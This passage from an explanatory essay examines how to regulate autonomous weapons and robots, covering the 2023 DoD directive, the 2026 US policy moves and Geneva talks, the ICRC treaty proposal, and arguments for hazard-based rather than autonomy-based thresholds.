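Crossing that line can trigger a review, but it isn't forbidden. ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapon System Directive* (2023) explains that senior officials must conduct an additional review of certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Commanders and operators must also be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Breaking Defense reported that the revised directive doesn't prohibit any particular weapon. The threshold is useful because the review is a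 definite consequence. Whether human judgment is "appropriate" is much harder to observe, especially for outsiders who can't see classified records.

US policy is changing quickly. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered that the directive be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. A Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would write the human-judgment requirement into law, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports. The Army has orders to speed up the fielding of "autonomous fires" and other autonomous systems by fiscal year 2028, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

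CSIS also argues for treating the "kill chain", the linked sensors, software and weapons that find and strike a target, as a single weapon system. Otherwise a military could stay below the threshold by dividing the work among separate systems. Software in a command centre might pick the target and direct an ordinary missile to it, and neither would count as an autonomous weapon by itself.

Countries have not agreed on an international threshold. In November 2026, they met in Geneva to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus. Around 100 countries supported binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

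Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text weakened overnight. At about two in the morning, it still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. Løvold favours a treaty and calls the result non-committal.

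The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, was more positive. In Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), she calls the agreement a "significant achievement" and says a binding instrument is still possible. A group of government experts now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status. According to both accounts, the countries didn't commit to a binding treaty, and any one of them can still block it.

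The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restrict the rest. Distinguishing people from other targets avoids some of the difficulty of defining a human decision. The treaty would restrict a gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles and prohibit one that automatically shoots at people. A weapon that targets vehicles with people inside would still be hard to classify.

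### The case against thresholds

The main objection to autonomy thresholds is that autonomy rises gradually, so any threshold will treat two nearly identical robots differently. Autonomy also depends on the task and the place, so the same delivery robot could fall on different sides of the threshold on a campus and in a town centre.

Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning and that people routinely confuse narrower terms. It warns that this imprecision can lead to dangerous oversights when militaries deploy the weapons. It recommends keeping the categories but defining them more tightly.

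Manufacturers can also game thresholds. If robots that work for more than an hour without human contact needed an expensive safety test, a manufacturer could avoid the test by having someone press a pointless button every 59 minutes, without making the robot any safer.

The alternative is to regulate by hazard, meaning what a machine could do to people, however independently it works. One measure is the energy of a moving body, which is half its mass times its speed squared. With rough, invented figures, three machines that all work without an operator look very different:

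| Machine | Mass | Speed | Energy of movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum cleaner | 4 kg | 0.3 m/s | About 0.2 joules |
| Small humanoid | 35 kg | 1.5 m/s | About 40 joules |
| Robotaxi at 30 mph | 2,000 kg | 13.4 m/s | About 180,000 joules |

The robotaxi has about a million times as much kinetic energy as the vacuum cleaner. An autonomy threshold groups them together, while a hazard rule would exempt the vacuum cleaner and apply mainly to the car. Hazards are also harder to disguise than autonomy, since an inspector can weigh a robot and measure its speed without asking who was supervising it.

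Much of the Machinery Regulation is based on risk, which it defines as a combination of how likely an injury is and how bad it would be. It has special procedures for dangerous equipment such as circular saws and chainsaws.

A threshold based on hazard alone isn't enough for learning robots, because the danger depends partly on what the policy does. A slow, weak humanoid has little kinetic energy, but it can turn on a gas tap. A hazard assessment may also soon be out of date if the robot's policy changes every few minutes, so even a regulator who cares only about hazards needs a rule for when to repeat it, which would be a threshold for learning.

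Hazards also rise gradually, but regulators still set thresholds for them. The Machinery Regulation's special procedures cover certain metal presses with moving parts that can travel more than 6 millimetres at more than 30 millimetres a second. A press that moves at 29 millimetres a second is hardly safer than one that moves at 31, but manufacturers have to know which procedure to follow, and officials have to be able to approve or refuse. Similarly, when a company wants to remove the safety drivers from its cars, the regulator has to either grant or refuse the permit.

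Regulators can use hazard to decide how strict to be, and autonomy to decide which safeguards a machine needs. A vacuum cleaner would then need no new safeguards if its operator were removed, while a car would need proof that it can stop safely by itself. If the car also learned in service, it would need retesting or an approved plan of changes as well. The manufacturer couldn't avoid this added duty by having someone press a button every 59 minutes, because the duty would depend on whether the software had changed since its last test.
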